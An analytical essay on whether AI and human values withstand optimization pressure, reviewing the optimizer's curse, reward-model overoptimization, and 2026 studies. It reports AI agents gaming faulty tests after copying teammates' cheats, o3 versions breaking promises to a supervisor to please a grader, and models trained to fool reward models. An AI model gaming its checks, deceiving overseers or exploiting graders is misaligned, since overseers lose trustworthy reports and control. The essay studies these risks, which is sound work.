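Suppose an agent considers many plans, an evaluator scores each one, and the agent picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's real worth plus some error, so picking the highest score favours plans the evaluator has overrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If the plans are all equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning score is too high by about 1.5σ on average with 10 plans, 3.2σ with 1,000 and 4.9σ with a million. Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic, because a human or neural-network evaluator may have a few enormous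 errors, and a wide enough search will find them.

Turner's example is a mother who wants her son to stop misbehaving and work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care only about how highly she would rate his behaviour, so he considers each plan and picks the one he thinks she would rate highest. At first this means studying. Then he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realizing it, rates plans a little higher when they involve the gym, so he studies less and spends more time there. As he grows cleverer he looks for larger errors in her ratings, and eventually finds some bizarre performance at the blackboard that, according to his model of her, would earn a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The performance involves no schoolwork, but it fits the motive she chose to give him, which was to do whatever she would rate highest.

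In the other version he cares about working hard. Before a maths lesson his friends start talking about a video game. He expects to daydream in class if he stays, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He has also judged a plan, but only as a way to get some work done. A plan that made him expect to work hard without leading him to do so would be no use to him, and he has no reason to look for one. This is the steering that Pope describes, and in Turner's account it comes from the value itself, without a separate defence.

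Turner accepts that the second boy can still go wrong. When a critic imagined the boy reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, Turner agreed that this could happen and said only that the boy wouldn't seek mistakes out. Wanting one thing can also bias a person's judgment about what serves their other desires, as when someone who wants a gold laptop decides that buying it would help the economy. Turner guesses that a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't engage in this kind of motivated reasoning. Human experience offers little support for this, since clever people are often good at finding reasons for what they already want.

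It is less clear whether anyone can build the second kind of agent. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, an online discussion, one contributor points out that agents trained by trial and error commonly have a network that estimates how good an outcome is and a procedure that searches for the actions with the highest estimate. The search will find errors in the estimates as well as good outcomes, so it acts as an adversary inside the agent. An opponent replies that a capable agent also chooses what to think about. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will have learned to think about geology but not to probe its own concept of a diamond for loopholes, so it may never find any loopholes that exist.

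The first contributor doubts that training would remove the habit of trying tricks. If the agent stumbles on a new error every 100 training steps, and correcting it takes 50, tricks work about half the time. Each correction changes the estimate without penalizing the habit that exposed the error. The opponent answers that habits that produce diamonds are rewarded throughout, so the tricks should lose influence. Neither has data, and the outcome probably depends on how often tricks succeed during training. Turner's distinction shows that a flaw in an agent's values needn't make the agent search for it, but leaves open whether ordinary training produces agents that don't search for such flaws.

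### From a monkey's neurons to the concept of "good"

An agent that cares about doing good also needs a reliable idea of what good is. A writer on an internet forum suggests that a machine's idea of good could be as reliable as ours. The argument starts from Guo and colleagues' finding that units in adversarially trained networks are no more sensitive to perturbations than a monkey's visual neurons. The writer then notes that the cerebral cortex has much the same structure everywhere, whether a region deals with vision, language or abstract planning, and infers that a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their concept of "dog". Since machines already match monkeys' robustness in vision, the writer reasons, they could presumably also learn a concept of "good" as robust as a person's.

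The writer argued that if a superintelligence rearranged someone's surroundings to excite that person's "virtue" neurons as much as possible, the surroundings would seem wonderfully virtuous to that person and to nobody else. The writer concluded that robust alignment is so hard that even humans don't have it, but a reader wondered whether the same facts made alignment rather easy.

Both conclusions assume that what holds for the concept of a dog also holds for the concept of goodness, and similar structure isn't enough to support that. Adversarial training changes only a network's weights, not its architecture, yet it makes a large difference to how sensitive the network is. If two networks with the same architecture can differ that much, so can two regions of cortex that have learned from different experience. Some of what makes people care about others may not be in the cortex at all.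 Byrnes places at least some innate drives in the hypothalamus, a much older structure deep in the brain. The sensitivity of single recording sites also isn't a direct measure of how sensitive judgements about dogs are, let alone judgements about right and wrong. Moral concepts could be more robust than visual ones, because people argue about moral questions for years, and the 2018 images mostly stopped working on people who had time to look.

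Adversarial training assumes that a slightly altered picture of a dog should keep the label "dog". But a small change to a description can reverse a moral verdict, as when "the patient agreed" becomes "the patient never agreed", so a network that had learned to ignore small changes would get such cases wrong. A trainer would have to ask people to label unfamiliar cases, and their answers would reflect any weaknesses in their judgment. The comparison with monkeys makes it a little more plausible that machines could match people's grasp of "good", but it doesn't measure how robust that grasp is.

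### What models say and what they do

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, have since revived the claim that failures under attack are weak evidence about an AI's values. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is their response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the alien behaviour of current models under jailbreaks and other exotic inputs as a guide to how a smarter AI might act in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues reply that we have no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to live in environments that select their inputs adversarially. They give more weight to everyday use, in which millions of people put AIs in situations their training never covered and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

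They are right that a bizarre answer to a bizarre prompt is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. But "no reason" is too strong. Pope had already said that some users will attack any model released to the public, and a more powerful AI would be a more attractive target. Barnett and colleagues also count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. In reward hacking, an AI gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, which doesn't require an exotic input.

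Pope's own evidence about meta-preferences was what models said when asked about jailbreaks. ChatGPT's replies seemed to express a preference against being jailbroken, and GPT-4's were clearer. Pope called these "weak versions" of the meta-preferences an AI would need, and noted that the models couldn't yet do anything to protect themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on friendly statements from a model that developers have trained to make them. Barnett and colleagues object that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. That is a fair objection to dismissing good behaviour, but an answer about jailbreaks only describes good behaviour, whereas by 2026 researchers could observe how models behaved as they worked.

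In 17 experiments, Vaid gave more than 20,000 AI agents programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Working alone, agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

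These cheats came from other agents on the team, and nobody had optimized them to corrupt anyone, so they weren't adversarial examples. That makes the result a bigger problem for Pope's argument, because non-robust values are supposed to guide behaviour well in ordinary situations, and reading a teammate's code is a routine part of an agent's work.

The agents may have changed their minds about what was allowed rather than abandoned a value. Many wrote that the record showed the approach was acceptable. Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and no such message. But a misunderstanding can't explain all the cheating, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats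 in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also got a method from the record, since it contained code that worked.

Some of the results fit Pope's picture better. The effect depended largely on the conversation the agent was in. When agents moved on to a second problem with a blank record, 70% of those who had seen a cheat accepted in the first record cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been blank. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the 70% fell to 39%. Warnings from honest teammates also helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. People also break rules more readily when they see others do it, as Vaid points out, and we don't usually call them misaligned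 for that.

The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so current training can produce a model that resists this influence. The ranking may not be stable, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Resisting a bad example also doesn't show that a model would choose not to look at one. To test Pope's claim more closely, researchers could tell agents that reading a teammate's cheat makes them likely to cheat, then check whether they leave the file unopened.

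## The case that human values have not faced comparable optimization pressure

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why so few researchers had compared human values to machine-learning systems, which fail on adversarial examples and in situations unlike their training. The parallel seemed obvious to Dai. The human brain is partly a collection of similar learning systems, which evolution put together without foresight, so Dai saw no reason to expect human values to escape the same problems. Dai had earlier thought of human misjudgements as something like software bugs that turn up in rare cases. The parallel suggested a worse problem, that people may judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and behave badly in many of the situations around it.

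This reverses Pope's argument from human fallibility. If Dai is right, human values may look decent because ordinary life has exposed most people only to situations where those values work.

### What a mistake in values would be

One objector questioned what it would mean for human values to have adversarial examples. A classifier that labels a dog "ostrich" is wrong about the dog, but an aligned AI is supposed to take a person's values as its standard, so it is unclear what those values could be wrong about. They may conflict or change from year to year, but those are different problems. Even if someone ranked two completely unfamiliar situations at random, the ranking wouldn't be wrong by that person's own standards.

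Dai had no formal answer, but thought some values were more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can justify philosophically, has a better claim to be "real" than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A judgment about a situation far outside the person's experience seems more like the value caused by the cosmic ray, and it would be odd to want an AI to maximize it. Dai later added that people may not value physical states directly, but only their mental models of them, in which case errors can enter as those models are built. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may in effect be adversarial examples against the part of the mind that judges how much we are helping.

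The charity example suggests a definition that doesn't depend on objective moral truth, by which a judgement is mistaken if the person would reject it after learning the facts and thinking it over without interference. A donor who wants to help people would stop giving on learning that the charity helps nobody, though the objector could fairly call that an error of fact. This definition is harder to apply when manipulation also changes what the person would conclude on reflection. A convert to a cult may think it over for years and still endorse the conversion. To call the conversion a mistake, we have to trust the person's earlier judgement over the later one, which is itself partly a judgement about values.

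Another researcher thought the parallel was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly. Quick intuitions may mislead people badly in unfamiliar situations, but deliberate reasoning has worked far outside the environment humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other. But both can err in the same direction, and some arguments may be extremely persuasive and wrong. Dai expected the check to stop most human manipulators, with exceptions such as Nazism and cults, but to fail under much stronger optimization.

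### How much optimization a judge can bear

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized increasingly hard against a reward model, which is an artificial judge of their quality. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, optimized answers against a small model, and then checked their true quality with the large one.

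In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means a harder search. Gao and colleagues expressed the pressure as a divergence, a measure of how far the winning answers differ statistically from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n it is

D = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of D, the true quality of the winner follows

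R = d(a − bd),

where R is the gain over an unselected answer, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in true quality (R) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
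| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Anything beyond that, including the return to zero, is extrapolation.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the decline. If the small model's errors were independent noise following a bell curve, a wider search would increase the gap between estimated and true quality but would never make true quality worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. This is Dai's worry on a small scale, since the judge is reliable on familiar cases and the search leads away from them. Larger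 reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to raise its score, required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence isn't a universal measure of optimization pressure. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a person's upbringing or an AI's training applied more pressure. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for models that were.

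Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, D),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Past the point where D reaches about log M, further search adds nothing and may do harm. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak quality followed the square root of log M closely, though log M itself fitted almost as well.

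According to the theory, the number of answers worth searching with best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because D is close to log n − 1. Ten times as much human feedback therefore supports a search over about ten times as many answers. But the gain grows very slowly, since doubling it requires multiplying log M by four, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

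An attacker that learns from its failures can find flaws more efficiently than best-of-n sampling. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model trained to produce answers that fool reward models. It reliably fooled even large, leading ones. Adding those answers to the reward models' training data made the reward models more robust.

### Knowledge, attempts and planning

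Nobody has drawn a curve like Gao's for a person's values. But we can compare the conditions under which people and AIs face attack.

An attacker's knowledge of the target matters a lot. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes attackers who know only roughly how a system works from those who can query it and those who have its weights and code. A manipulator can question a person but can't read the connections in their brain. This limit probably protects people strongly, since attacks on the monkey's neurons grew much stronger once the researchers had a better model of those neurons. By contrast, developers have their AI's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

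People also limit the number of attempts, because they remember the last trick, grow suspicious and leave. An attacker with a copy of an AI can restore it to the same state after every failure and try again. The FAR.AI essay describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo and won 97% of its games. KataGo was built to withstand opponents, so even great skill at a competitive task may not protect a system from an attacker that has prepared specifically for it.

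Each attempt to change human values is slow, and a preacher learns far less from a failed sermon about what to change than an attacker learns from a gradient. Still, preachers, advertisers and propagandists have tried their methods on billions of people over centuries, and the methods that worked have spread. Someone could argue that this amounts to a very large search, and that ordinary decency has largely survived it.

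Optimization pressure can also come from a system's own planning. One commenter replied to Pope that ChatGPT may not try to jailbreak itself, but an agent with a persistent goal might, because some effective ways of reaching almost any goal would break the agent's constraints. If developers noticed and corrected this behaviour, the correction would also favour agents that hid it. The commenter found ChatGPT's stated dislike of jailbreaks only somewhat reassuring, because ChatGPT had nothing to gain from being jailbroken.

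This argument is strongest when the constraints are separate from what the agent wants. Turner's hardworking schoolboy has no reason to get around his wish to work hard. But most agents want several things. Someone who wants to be both rich and honest can make money by finding an excuse to lie, and people often do. An AI with several values could face the same temptation and could examine far more excuses.

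### An alarm that the search can beat

Pope's precautions depend on the agent recognizing the danger, but searching through many plans works against its ability to do so as well as against its values.

Suppose an agent compares a million plans, and a thousand of them would corrupt its values. Because of flaws in the agent's judgement, those thousand score higher than every other plan. The agent has an alarm that catches each corrupting plan 99% of the time, independently of the others. On average ten slip through, and the agent picks one of them because they have the highest remaining scores. The chance that the alarm catches all thousand is about 1 in 23,000. An agent with the same values and the same alarm that considered only ten of the million plans, chosen at random, would pick a corrupting plan about once in 10,000 decisions.

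A meta-preference could therefore protect people, who usually consider only a few options, and still fail in an AI that considers a million. The numbers are invented, and an alarm that improved along with the search would do better. The agent could also search less or stay close to plans that it understands. That seems sensible, and Pope could say that a cautious agent would do exactly that. But the agent would also give up some good plans, and developers who compete on performance might not train it to do so.

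Dai points out that people who are sure they need no further moral development can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who hope to learn from others can't do that, because a good argument may change their values too. They have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is harder than recognizing torture.

### Whether human feedback can keep up

FAR.AI's essay allows that an aligned AI need not be dangerous just because attackers can exploit it, which is close to Pope's view. The essay focuses more on the risk from systems that help to train the AI. Many alignment methods use one model to score another, as when a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. If the scorer has flaws, the chatbot gets higher scores by exploiting them, so training rewards attacks on the scorer. The essay estimates a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before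 AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they never would.

In an online exchange, a critic argued that fragile reward models make training more expensive rather than more dangerous, because a reward model only has to be right about answers close to those the AI currently gives. When the AI starts exploiting a flaw, human judges see the results, and their feedback corrects the reward model. Training then continues until the next flaw appears. The critic expected larger models to need less feedback, and companies to have strong commercial reasons to fix such failures. The judges must still avoid being fooled by the AI, but the critic considered that a different problem.

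A defender of the essay accepted much of this for ordinary training on human feedback, but thought the training might need far too many corrections. The number might grow in proportion to the task if each correction taught the reward model a general lesson, but exponentially if people had to correct most flaws one by one. Teaching an AI to outperform every human could also take much more training than bringing out an ability it already has, and people might not be able to judge its answers fast enough. Some answers would be too complex for people to judge at all.

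A calculation by Gao and colleagues gives the critic more support than one might expect. For reinforcement learning they found that R = d(a − b log d). If developers cover the same distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, this becomes

R = d(a − b log(d/k)).

If the length of each stage, d/k, stays fixed and short enough, quality keeps rising with d, and the number of new reward models grows only in proportion to d. But Gao and colleagues assumed that each new reward model would be as good as the last, and the defender doubts this when answers become harder to judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows the decline in quality, but that each round helps less.

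The two also disagreed about whether occasionally rewarding an AI for exploiting its reward model would change how it behaves elsewhere. The critic saw little reason to think it would. The defender worried that some part of the AI might learn to fool the training process, and that further training might only make it better at this.

A later experiment bears on that disagreement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader, the program that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise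 a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

The copies from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Late versions also followed the grader more on harmless coding style choices, although the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the gap grew similarly on a test that pressured the model to falsify records.

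These results come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. The documents weren't adversarial examples, since nobody had searched for wording that would make the model dishonest. Still, the results make it harder to assume that the side effects of training against a grader are harmless. A late version of the model that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have looked trustworthy in 91% of cases, but much of that honesty would have disappeared if it had stopped believing this. A model that cares what its grader rewards also has a reason to look for flaws in the grader, though the experiment doesn't show that these models do.

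### When people are the target

The critic's defence of human feedback depends on human judges whom the AI can't fool. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the online experiments with pairs of pictures, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) raised the possibility that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people. Sohl-Dickstein described sometimes scrolling through Twitter for two hours, though its algorithm only rearranged existing posts. A system that used a person's online history to generate video, sound and text just for them could be much harder to resist.

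The small effects in the picture experiments are weak support for such a large fear, and spending too long on Twitter one evening isn't a change of values. The stronger reason for concern is that AI could remove the two protections people have had. A service that records someone's reactions for years learns a lot about them. It can also practise on a model of the person without making the real person suspicious or driving them away, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a network before using it to steer real people.

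Even a well-meaning AI could do damage. Dai notes that it will face choices it doesn't know how to make on someone's behalf, and that the way it asks may shape the answer. If it is too cautious, it will be stuck, and if it isn't cautious enough, it may corrupt the values it is trying to serve. The objector who asked what a mistake in values could mean thought a very intelligent AI would foresee this and take care. Dai replied that many people don't worry much about their values being corrupted, and that an AI that shared their priorities might not try very hard to prevent it.
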